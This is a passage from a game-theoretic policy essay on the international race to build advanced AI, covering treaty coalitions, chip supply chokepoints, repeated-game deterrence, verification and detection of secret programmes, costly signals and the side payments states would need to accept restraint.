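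Suppose, in the running example, that the two leading states race at a 15 percent risk and a third country would suffer from either one's victory as much as a loser does. The third country's expected payoff is −2.20, the same as for a state that restrains alone, while each racer's is −1.35. The third country therefore has more to gain from a treaty than the states that would have to sign it first, and it cannot change the result through its own AI programme. If it trusts one of the racers to treat it well, it does better, but it still faces the full risk of catastrophe.

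A state that cannot win the race is not tempted to join it, so nobody needs to offer it anything to hold back. It can still help make other states' restraint easier to believe and harder to evade. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to superintelligence, explains how countries outside its proposed treaty could weaken it. Members could secretly move forbidden research to those countries, and a few skilled researchers who emigrated could greatly help a foreign programme. Companies there could also undercut companies that obey the rules, which would then lobby their own governments to stay out of the treaty. Even a harmless outsider needs to be monitored, which costs money.

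Each country that joins the treaty closes one of these routes, and some also control part of the chip supply. American companies design most AI chips, but Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, two of them Korean, make most of the memory the chips need. MIRI believes that a coalition of China, the United States and their close allies would make it virtually impossible for anyone else to produce the most advanced hardware, so the treaty could work without every country. If so, the rivals that matter are the countries that could get enough chips, and their number may be closer to four than to 190.

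The chips are a weaker barrier if outsiders learn to train dangerous systems with fewer of them. MIRI expects a chip-poor country to need many years to do this, but warns that the barrier weakens the longer governments wait.

Smaller countries may still hesitate to join, because monitoring is expensive relative to their economies. MIRI proposes that richer members pay most of that cost and give newcomers access to the coalition's computing clusters for harmless uses. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services and get no chips. A member that withdrew would have twelve months to help dismantle its large clusters, and would remain a target for sanctions or sabotage if it then raced.

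It is less clear whether such countries can start the process. Some proposals have them form a coalition without either superpower and use trade restrictions to draw the superpowers in. Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that the idea that middle powers can substantially influence frontier development in the United States and China is untenable, and that they should prepare for the effects of AI instead. His objection is strongest for a country that has only its vote to offer. It is weaker for the Netherlands or Taiwan, although either would take a considerable risk by using its position against a superpower that protects it. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would make the United States and China the first members of its governing council. States with particular leverage over AI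 could join later, but the council would stay small so that it could act quickly.

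## How the game changes when development takes years

Most of the models so far treat the race as a single decision. Roussel and colleagues concede in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that it would be more realistic to model a series of moves, with the breakthrough becoming more likely over time. A state that has years to act can watch its rival, change course and retaliate.

### Punishment when one breakthrough ends the game

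Players who expect to meet repeatedly can escape a prisoner's dilemma without paying each other. Each holds back as long as the other does and threatens to race if the other cheats. In the harshest version, called a grim trigger, a player responds to a single violation by racing forever. The threat works if the players care enough about the future and do not know which round will be the last. If they do know, both cheat in the last round because no punishment can follow. Since they will cheat in the last round anyway, the threat cannot deter cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round back to the first.

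This argument is hard to apply to AGI because AGI arrives only once, and a state that cheats may win outright before its rival can punish it. Abraham and colleagues therefore extend their model to many rounds. As before, A and B are the payoffs for coming first and second, x is the chance that the slower country comes first, and c is the shared harm if anyone accelerates. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, in which case the countries collect interim returns from ordinary AI progress and play again. Each earns C if both keep to the normal pace and D if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns F.

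In the simpler version, each country picks a pace and keeps it until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

The terms with A and B give a country's gain at the finish from having accelerated alone, which is 12 − c in the earlier example (A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3). On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass before AGI arrives, or nine rounds at p = 0.9 and one at p = 0.5. The left side spreads that gain over those rounds. The result is how much more a country must earn per round from mutual restraint than from racing alone.

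| | AGI is distant (p = 0.9) | AGI is near (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| c = 8 (prisoner's dilemma in a single round) | 0.44 | 4 |
| c = 20 (stag hunt in a single round) | −0.89 | −8 |

With c = 8, restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI approaches, because fewer rounds remain to make up for the prize. With c = 20, restraint gets easier to sustain, because a country's payoff from racing alone would have to be 0.89 higher per round to break it when AGI is distant, but 8 higher when AGI is near.

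C − F could be positive, because a crash programme is expensive, or negative, because a country with faster progress has better products to sell. Suppose racing alone earns 2 more per round. Two countries with c = 20 would then race while AGI was distant and have reason to hold back once it was near. Countries could therefore race over commercial AI for years and still face a stag hunt at the end.

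The grim trigger does better than this table suggests. Suppose c = 8 and, for simplicity, interim returns are equal whatever the countries do. A country that breaks the agreement expects 74 instead of 70 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI does not arrive, both countries race from then on, and each expects 62. Cheating gains 4 if AGI arrives, with probability 1 − p, and loses 8 if it does not, with probability p, so it is worthwhile only if p is below one third. The threat can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma until the chance of AGI arriving in the next round exceeds two thirds.

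That result depends on the generous assumption that a head start disappears once the rival starts racing too. If the cheating country kept its 70 percent chance of coming first, its expected payoff would be 74 whether or not the rival raced, so the threat of retaliation would not deter it. The model also keeps p fixed. If both governments could foresee the round in which AGI would arrive, restraint would unravel in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium even in the last round.

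Interim returns can also make racing attractive to both sides at once, as when D is larger than C. In the game used for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each round is a deadlock because both players get a higher payoff when both are careless than when both are careful. But once the risk of losing everything exceeds about 13 percent, the race as a whole becomes a dilemma.

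### Keeping pace with safety research

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models the race without rounds. Each of the two firms can set its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (an all-out race), while safety research advances at a fixed speed g in between. The danger described earlier begins when the leading firm's AI passes this safety threshold. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can then strike at a rate, called the hazard, that may grow with the AI's distance above the threshold. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

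Two firms at the threshold can "pace", meaning they advance exactly as fast as safety research does. The earlier ranges of low, middling and high danger have exact boundaries here. In the low range, where the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and pacing forever is not. In the high range, above (1 − g)α, pacing forever is an equilibrium and racing is not. In the middle range, both are equilibria.

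In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the discount rate is 3, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table gives each firm's payoff at three hazard levels, assuming for simplicity that the hazard does not grow with distance.

| Hazard above the threshold | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | racing |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | either |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | pacing |

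At 0.3, both firms do better racing together than pacing together, which is a deadlock. No threat can make them slow down, because a firm that always races gets at least the payoff from racing together, whatever its rival does. At 0.9, the firms are in a stag hunt. At 1.2, a firm gains from slowing to the safe speed for a while even if its rival never does, which is close to a harmony game.

There is no prisoner's dilemma in the table because each firm sees what the other is doing and can respond at once. A firm that speeds up gains no lead, so the firms can only pace together or race together. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the threat of a permanent race sustains pacing exactly when pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together.

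Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and a hazard of 0.3 is now enough to rule out all-out racing. In the earlier result, sharing safety research could turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma because restraint meant stopping. In that case, better research makes racing less frightening but doesn't change what a firm gives up by stopping. Here restraint means keeping pace with safety research, so better research also lets the cautious firm move faster, and in this model that effect is stronger.

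### What secrecy does

AI companies use their best models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh model this by assuming that a rival sees a model only after a lag L, when the firm deploys it. Before any punishment begins, a firm can race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g) that its rival never closes. This brings back the prisoner's dilemma, and pacing holds only if the lag is short enough.

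The longest tolerable lag increases with the danger. In the example above, it is 0.09 of the model's time units when the hazard is 0.6, and 0.61 when the hazard is 0.9. Once the hazard reaches 1, any lag is tolerable, because a firm would pace even if it knew that its rival was racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators placed inside the companies could report progress before deployment, which would in effect shorten the lag.

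A companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), reaches a starker conclusion for firms that cannot restart once they stop. In its model, danger comes from developing the technology rather than from using it, so the risk ends when the last firm stops. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at or before a certain ceiling, since a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain. But when firms are only moderately sure that their rival is rational, faster detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

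### How much of the race comes from the prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the November 2026 paper described earlier, three racing laboratories face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 6 percent under one common rule. Gan also asks why the laboratories would go that fast.

Each laboratory decides what share of its computing power goes into research on more capable AI, and keeps to that share throughout. Delay has a benefit, because safety researchers learn more before each new level of capability, and a cost, because the laboratories spend more months running dangerous systems. Gan combines the two into the "value of a month", the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard. When every laboratory puts half of its computing power into capability research, this value is 8.3 percent. An industry under a common rule would accept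 the delay for anything above 0.25 percent, which is the cost of receiving its money a month later. A laboratory that decides alone demands much more:

| Why a laboratory resists a month of delay | Percent a month |
|---|---|
| Its income arrives later | 0.25 |
| Two thirds of the danger it adds falls on the other laboratories | 0.50 |
| It is less likely to win the prize | 7.50 |
| Total | 8.25 |

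The last figure comes from an assumption, not a measurement. Gan assumed that laboratories race at 50 percent and chose the strength of the contest to make that an equilibrium, so the prize accounts for whatever the other two forces do not. At that setting, a laboratory with a one-year head start has 2.5 times the odds of winning of an otherwise equal rival.

The earlier figures for removing each force show that the share of the 69-point gap in risk due to the prize depends on which force is removed first. This is because a laboratory that counts only a third of the danger it adds behaves as if all its private gains from speed, including the prize, were three times as large.

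| Share of the gap due to the prize | Risk at full speed 75% | Risk at full speed 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Prize removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Shared hazard removed first | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The prize is thus the larger cause in the more dangerous scenario, while the shared hazard is the slightly larger cause in the milder one. The calibration fails when the risk is below about 12 percent, because discounting and the shared hazard alone would push the laboratories past 50 percent. The median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was only 5 percent, so the split is of little use to a government that accepts that estimate.

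The number of competitors also matters. With two laboratories, each puts 11 percent of its computing power into capability research and the risk is 53 percent. With four, each puts in the maximum of 95 percent and the risk is 81 percent. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model and finds that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Tan's "suicide region" has the same structure.

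The two models differ on what one cautious competitor can achieve. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that if a company can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals hardly slow down. When one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the others cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls only to 57 percent, a little over a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. When the laboratories are nearly equal, rivals can even speed up in response if the prize is small compared with what each surviving laboratory is worth.

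More effort on safety does not slow the laboratories either. In September 2026, five AI companies and the chip maker Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits, which sets no limit on speed. Gan estimates that if such measures raised the share of computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to about 54 percent, but capability research would rise from 50 to 75 percent. The same safety effort under a common rule on speed would reduce the risk to 4 percent.

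### From firms to states

Gan's laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma even though racing is extremely dangerous. By the paper's formulas, a laboratory that raced at full speed while the other two followed the common rule would face about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, yet it would still expect 1.4 times what it gets by complying. One reason is that it cannot lose more than the value of the company, so K, in the earlier notation, is small compared with V. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that firms care only about their profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of the losses to society.

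The results for firms are probably too pessimistic about the United States and China in one respect, because a government has a population to lose and its K should therefore be larger. They are too optimistic in other respects. A government can impose a common speed limit on laboratories in its own country, but nobody can impose one on two superpowers. Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common pace if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. Rival states could do this only by sharing their most sensitive research.

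States may also be slower to respond to cheating, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how much time they have to do so. In its example, two countries agree to pause when one is six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would take 12 months to catch up, because the leader's published and leaked ideas would help at first but run out as the gap closed. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so catching up would take 8.6 months if the follower resumed work after one year, and only 5.7 months after two. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, the time left to react becomes too short to support the agreement after 18.9 months, well short of the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed.

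The 18.9-month figure assumes that any lead by the follower, however brief, is decisive. In the simulation, a follower that cheated from the start would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first after restarting. If only reaching the final milestone first matters, this breakout would fail.

Gan also assumes a prisoner's dilemma between the two countries rather than deriving one. Each country puts a value of 4 on controlling the outcome alone, half of which it gets if both pause or both race. It values survival itself at 1. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. Racing costs 0.8 and pausing 0.2. Raising only the value of survival gives these payoffs:

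| Value of survival | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | chicken |
| 10 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 7.8 | harmony |

A government that values survival at 10 has no incentive to cheat. One that values it at 5 would cheat on a partner that stayed paused, but if its partner cheated, it would stay paused rather than double the danger by racing too. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and a partner that knows this can cheat without being punished. Deterrence can sustain the agreement only if survival is worth less than 3, and the agreement holds without deterrence only if survival is worth more than 8. Between those values, a government is too afraid of catastrophe to punish cheating but would still cheat on a partner that stayed paused.

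## How much trust and verification a stag hunt needs

A state in a stag hunt wants to hold back if its rival holds back and to race if its rival races. It has to choose without knowing, so the choice depends on b, the probability it gives to the rival's restraint. Holding back yields an expected payoff of bR + (1 − b)S, and racing yields bT + (1 − b)P. The two are equal when b is

b* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

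This value, b*, is the critical belief. A state does better to hold back if it thinks the probability that its rival will hold back is above b*, and better to race if it thinks the probability is below. P − S is what a state loses by holding back when its rival races, and R − T is what it loses by racing when its rival holds back. In the running example, b* simplifies to (1 − q)V / (qK).

| Risk of catastrophe (q) | P − S | R − T | Critical belief |
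|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0 | 100% |
| 11% | 0.89 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 63% |
| 20% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 44% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 4.00 | 11% |

At the crossover risk of 10 percent, a state has reason to race unless it is certain that its rival will not. At 11 percent the game is already a stag hunt, and two states that trusted each other completely would keep a treaty, but an 11 percent doubt about whether the other will comply is enough to restart the race.

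The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten distinguished payoff-dominant equilibria from risk-dominant ones. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if every player prefers it to the alternative, as is true of mutual restraint in every stag hunt here. In a symmetric game like this one, an equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either strategy. Restraint is risk-dominant only if b* is below 50 percent, which in the running example requires a risk above 18 percent. Between 10 and 18 percent, both states prefer mutual restraint, but a government that knows nothing about its rival's plans should race. The mean answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 16.2 percent, falls in this range.

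A worse defeat raises the critical belief, although it has no effect on the crossover. If the payoff from losing is −3 instead of −1, the critical belief at a 15 percent risk rises from 63 to 77 percent. Speeches about how terrible it would be to come second therefore make a treaty harder to keep, even when the game remains a stag hunt. With the payoff from losing at −1, if a second racer raises the risk from 15 to 20 percent, the critical belief falls from 63 to 44 percent, because a state that joins the race also adds to its own danger.

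### How good the inspectors have to be

Katzke and Futerman argue that "verification could be far from perfect and still enable cooperation". They illustrate the game with this table:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10, 10 | 2, 0 |
| Defect | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The first number in each cell normally belongs to the player who chooses the row. Read that way, a state that cooperates with a defector gets 2 and the defector gets 0, so cooperation is always the better choice and requires no trust. But the accompanying text describes a stag hunt, so the column player's payoff must come first. Then R is 10, T is 2, P is 1 and S is 0, which makes b* 1/9, or about 11 percent. A state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably race, as long as it puts the chance of cooperation above 11 percent.

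That is the critical belief in the running example at a 50 percent risk, and most estimates of the danger are far lower. Katzke and Futerman chose the numbers to illustrate a structure, and the critical belief is very different, at 90 percent, in their example of a United States that builds out of fear of China. In that example, the United States would hold back only if it put the chance that China will build superintelligence below 10 percent.

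They also attribute the low requirement to the wide gap between the good equilibrium and the bad one, R − P, but the formula for the critical belief does not include that gap. When the loss from defeat is 3, the gap at a 15 percent risk widens from 1.35 to 2.20, yet the state needs more trust. The danger a state would face even if it raced alone lowers the critical belief.

The claim about imperfect verification holds up better than the table. Suppose inspectors would catch a racing rival half the time and never raise a false alarm. A government that thought its rival was 50 percent likely to hold back would raise that estimate to 67 percent after a clean report, which is enough to justify holding back too at a 15 percent risk. At an 11 percent risk, the inspectors would have to catch a racing rival 89 percent of the time.

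Repeated clean reports raise trust further. A government that starts at 20 percent reaches 33 percent after one such report, 50 after two and 67 after three. This supports Katzke and Futerman's expectation that verification would mainly establish initial trust, which would grow as both sides kept the treaty. But a project hidden well enough to escape one inspection may escape the next for the same reason, in which case later reports add little.

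### Detection as a deterrent

Inspectors can also change the payoffs, because a state that discovers a secret race can restart its own programme. Let d be the probability that the state discovers the race early enough to regain an even chance of winning. Both states then get P with probability d. Otherwise, the state that races alone gets T and the state that holds back gets S.

In the running example, this multiplies the critical belief by 1 − d. At a 15 percent risk and d = 0.5, the payoff from racing alone falls from −0.50 to −0.93, and the payoff from restraining alone rises from −2.20 to −1.78. The critical belief drops from 63 to 31 percent.

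At a 5 percent risk, the game without inspections is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 0.50 if the rival never notices and −0.45 if it notices in time. The temptation disappears once d is above

(T − R) / (T − P) = 0.50 / 0.95

or about 53 percent, and nobody has to pay the rival anything. What restrains a government here is the presence of the rival's inspectors on its own territory, not the news that its rival has stopped.

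| Chance of timely detection | Critical belief at q = 5% | Critical belief at q = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none (prisoner's dilemma) | 63% |
| 50% | none (prisoner's dilemma) | 31% |
| 60% | 84% | 25% |
| 80% | 42% | 13% |

A detection probability just above 53 percent turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but one where cooperating makes sense only if each state is nearly sure the other will too. A treaty between states that see only a 5 percent risk would need a detection probability closer to 80 percent.

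Detection deters only if a response follows. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington tends not to act on violations, in order to protect the negotiating process. If inspectors have an 80 percent chance of finding a secret programme and the government has a 60 percent chance of acting on the finding, d is only 48 percent, which is too low at a 5 percent risk. A more hopeful analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, concludes that rivals can agree on arms control even in tense times and that people often misunderstand how violations affect agreements.

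False alarms do the opposite harm, leading a state to race against a partner that has kept its word. Whether both sides see the mistake may matter as much as how often it happens. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) surveys models in which public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap both sides in conflict. This is a reason to have inspectors give both governments the same report rather than have each rely on its own spies.

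### The breakout objection

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that the temptation to break out with a secret crash programme would wreck any AI treaty. He contrasts AI with the nuclear treaties of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of weapons, so a side that cheated by building a few more could not have overwhelmed the other. At zero weapons, or during rapid technological change, a small violation can be decisive.

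Aschenbrenner's argument combines a temptation to break out with a fear that others will. The running example already assumes his premise that a lone racer always comes first. Even so, at a 15 percent risk, racing alone is worth −0.50, so there is no temptation, and the fear is manageable for a state that is at least 63 percent confident that its rival will comply, even if it has no inspectors. At a 5 percent risk, the temptation is real. If a lead of only months were decisive, a response would nearly always come too late, d would be close to 0, and Aschenbrenner would be right that no treaty could hold without some other penalty or reward.

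Political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer a partial answer even for that case in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They model a state that may secretly arm and a rival that may monitor it. If monitoring reveals only whether the state is arming, some deal is always possible, however fast the state could arm and however slowly the rival would reply. Without a deal, the state would arm anyway and the rival would respond just as slowly. Under a deal with good enough monitoring, the rival gives up nothing by waiting, and both save the cost of the race. This carries over to AI only if a paused programme can restart at once.

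Coe and Vaynman also agree with Aschenbrenner that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating on it changes less. Similarly, a treaty that let both states keep strong AI systems and develop them slowly might be easier to maintain than a complete ban.

### How long detection stays timely

Gan calculates how much time a state would have to respond, using the pause described earlier, in which one country is six months behind the other. With Gan's payoffs, the formula above shows that a 32 percent chance of detection removes the incentive to cheat. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, so inspections would be good enough if they took an average of 31 months to uncover a hidden programme. A country that cheated anyway would have a 68 percent chance of going undetected.

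After two years, when the catch-up time is down to 5.7 months, inspectors have to work about twice as fast, at twice the cost. Each country gains 1.5 from cooperating, and once monitoring costs more than that, neither would sign. The date when this happens depends heavily on the terms:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
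| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Both countries do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | never |

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, so the direction of each change is more informative than the dates. Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, which raises the value of keeping it. In the last row, a follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, so a pause between near-equals is harder to police. The American lead in computing power would make China reluctant to accept a freeze, but it would also give Washington time to react to a violation.

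Greater danger does not always make a pause easier to sustain in Gan's simulation, where a full-speed race between the two countries ends in catastrophe about 80 percent of the time. At that risk, the leader would rather stay paused than restart in response to a violation, so its threat to restart is not credible and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. The agreement can then hold until month 10.4, at Gan's original monitoring cost.

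### Hidden projects

A state must also consider whether a rival is running a secret programme that its inspectors never visit. Katzke and Futerman expect a superintelligence project to be too large to hide, and they think that whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on the chips would make up for one another's gaps. The size of the project is the strongest part of this argument, because random inspections are more likely to detect tampering on a large scale. For the self-reporting chips described earlier, Aarne and Petrie propose examining one finished device in a thousand. That would catch a batch of 1,000 tampered chips 63 percent of the time. By the same formula, the detection rate would be only about 10 percent for a batch of 100 and more than 99 percent for a batch of 5,000.

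A state could evade such checks by making ordinary chips in secret or stockpiling old ones. It could also extract a powerful finished model by tampering with a single device, which is much easier to hide than a training run. Verification should therefore work best before anyone has a model worth stealing.

Finding one secret data centre leaves other states unsure how many more there are. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to restore trust. They also describe a choice between chips that only report violations and chips that prevent them. With chips that only report, every state keeps usable computing power, so a victim of cheating can respond quickly, but the treaty can collapse into a race overnight. Chips that prevent violations make cheating harder, but a state that found a way around them would race while its rivals'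 chips stayed locked.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, note that it is hard to prove that something does not exist. To rule out unknown systems, a rival might have to track large amounts of computing power throughout the other country, which few governments would welcome.

### Transparency against security

Coe and Vaynman think this reluctance is the main reason arms control is rare. Inspectors who can tell whether a base holds forbidden weapons can also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal, and sometimes no level of monitoring does both.

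They find this problem in three settings that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections although it had nothing left to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would accept no general limits without them. Only the limits on large warships succeeded, because spies could count the ships. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside.

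Security concerns set a maximum for d, and the payoffs set the minimum that a treaty needs. If two military establishments would tolerate inspections with a d of at most 40 percent, no treaty could hold at a 5 percent risk, where the minimum is 53 percent. At an 8 percent risk the minimum is 22 percent, and a treaty becomes possible. Above the crossover there is no minimum, although inspections still reduce the trust that a state needs. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state would want to arm if there were no deal, and they do not consider a weapon that its own builder fears.

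Katzke and Futerman concede that the trade-off would defeat arms control for AI in general, but they expect superintelligence to be an exception. They draw on *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023), which studies how two features of a technology affect cooperation: how easily others can distinguish its military from its civilian uses, and how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. No military or economy yet depends on a superintelligence, and states could train new models in different buildings from the ones that run their military AI.

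The claim about distinguishing uses is weaker. Inspectors might have to look at a company's code and data, the secrets it most wants to protect, to tell a forbidden project from its next product. The chips that Aarne and Petrie describe could in principle report whether a run obeyed the rules without revealing anything else, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may take several years to develop.

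States that expect a rival to deceive them sometimes sign agreements with it anyway. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that they may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification when a change of leader or social unrest in the rival country makes its intentions uncertain. For a state that already deeply distrusted its rival, this uncertainty is an improvement.

### Signals that only a trustworthy state would send

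A state can also make its rival more confident that it will cooperate by doing something that a state planning to cheat would not do. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, shows that such signals can work if trustworthy states will risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones. Kydd discusses the case of Mikhail Gorbachev, who in 1988 announced a unilateral cut of 500,000 Soviet troops.

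In the running example, suppose a signal would fully convince a rival that would otherwise race. A state that sees a 15 percent risk would gain 1.35 from convincing it, because both states would then hold back instead of racing. A state that sees a 5 percent risk would race once its rival had stopped, and would gain 0.95. A signal that lowers the sender's payoff by 1.1, such as dismantling expensive data centres, therefore meets the condition, because it is worth sending only for the first state, which would in fact hold back.

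If the untrustworthy state sees the same 15 percent risk but values victory at 3, deceiving its rival is worth 1.70, so it will accept any loss that the trustworthy state would. Patell and Guest see this as the normal case when the prize is overwhelming power. They study a different kind of restraint, a promise not to use powerful AI to threaten rivals' survival, but their objection to "sunk costs" (losses that a state bears whatever it does later) applies here too. They also argue that public promises are weak, since a state that had escaped its rivals' power would have little to fear from a damaged reputation.

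They are more hopeful about costs that a state can recover by keeping its word. For example, a state could place a large number of AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy the chips if the state broke its promise. This arrangement suits a promise not to race even better than the promise Patell and Guest have in mind, because a state would need the chips to cheat. The state might recapture the chips by force, but it would have to do so before the host could destroy them.

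In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model with laboratory players and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. But the players in Kydd's theory have fixed intentions. Patell and Guest stress that a government's aims can change when its leaders do, or when it comes close to gaining great power, so a sincere signal from one president may reveal little about the next one's intentions. Inspections have the advantage of tracking what a state is doing, whoever is in charge.

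## How much compensation each game calls for

A state will race if its confidence that its rival will hold back is below the critical belief, unless someone compensates it for holding back. The same payoffs that determine the critical belief also determine how much compensation the state needs.

Suppose the state thinks its rival will restrain with probability b, and someone offers it a side payment t for restraining. Restraint then yields bR + (1 − b)S + t, and racing yields bT + (1 − b)P. The smallest payment that makes restraint as good as racing is

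t = (1 − b)(P − S) − b(R − T)

If the result is negative, the state needs no compensation. In a stag hunt, R − T is positive, so the last term reduces the compensation needed, and the reduction grows with trust. The last term increases the compensation needed in a prisoner's dilemma, where R − T is negative.

In the running example, the formula simplifies to t = (1 − q)V − bqK. A state that holds back gives up (1 − q)V whatever its rival does. It avoids the expected loss from a catastrophe, qK, only if the rival holds back too. The table gives the compensation t as a fraction of V, the value of winning safely.

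| Risk of catastrophe | Rival certain to restrain | 90% likely | 50% likely | Certain to race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.545 | 0.725 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.272 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| 11% | 0 | 0 | 0.395 | 0.89 |
| 15% | 0 | 0 | 0.175 | 0.85 |

These are enormous sums if victory means a lasting lead over every other country. For a state that trusts its rival completely, each extra percentage point of risk lowers the compensation it needs by 0.10, until it needs none at the crossover. Convincing such a state that the risk is 8 percent rather than 5 would therefore lower the required compensation by 0.30. A state that is sure its rival will race needs nearly the full value of victory in either game.

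### Temptation and fear

A state that trusted its rival completely would still require compensation of T − R to cooperate, which is the price of temptation. Any compensation it requires beyond that is the price of fear, which is (1 − b)qK in the running example.

At a 5 percent risk and 50 percent trust, the compensation needed is 0.725, of which 0.50 offsets temptation and 0.225 offsets fear. Raising trust to 90 percent cuts the fear part to 0.045 but leaves the temptation part unchanged, because only a payment or a punishment can remove it.

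At a 15 percent risk, the temptation is −0.50. At 50 percent trust, the fear is 0.675, so the compensation needed is their sum, 0.175, or 17.5 percent of the value of victory. One clean report from inspectors who would catch a racing rival half the time would raise that trust to 67 percent, and no compensation would then be needed. The report would surely cost less than the compensation it replaces.

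Inspections can also reduce the compensation needed to offset temptation if a cheated state would learn of the race in time to respond. With a 50 percent chance of timely detection, the compensation needed falls from 0.545 to 0.07 when risk is 5 percent and trust is 90 percent.

The formula assumes that the state keeps the payment even if its rival cheats and wins. If the winner could take the payment back, it would be worth only b times its face value. A state at 5 percent risk and 50 percent trust would then have to receive 1.45, which is more than victory is worth.

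### Matching the remedy to the problem

Scholars of international institutions began to sort cooperation problems in a similar way in the 1980s, though without estimating the compensation each called for. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), Duncan Snidal criticised the habit of treating the prisoner's dilemma as the only cooperation problem. He contrasted it with the coordination game, in which states have little reason to cheat once they have settled on an arrangement, such as a telecommunications standard.

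In her 1992 article *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, Lisa Martin argued that multilateral organisations can efficiently solve coordination problems but not "collaboration" problems such as the prisoner's dilemma. She also describes assurance problems, which are stag hunts, and "suasion" problems, in which a powerful state would cooperate anyway and a weaker one prefers to free-ride. The powerful state then has to threaten the weaker one or offer it something on another issue. The leader that pauses while the laggard races faces a suasion problem, and in the earlier example it could secure the laggard's restraint by giving it 0.09 of the value of a safe win.

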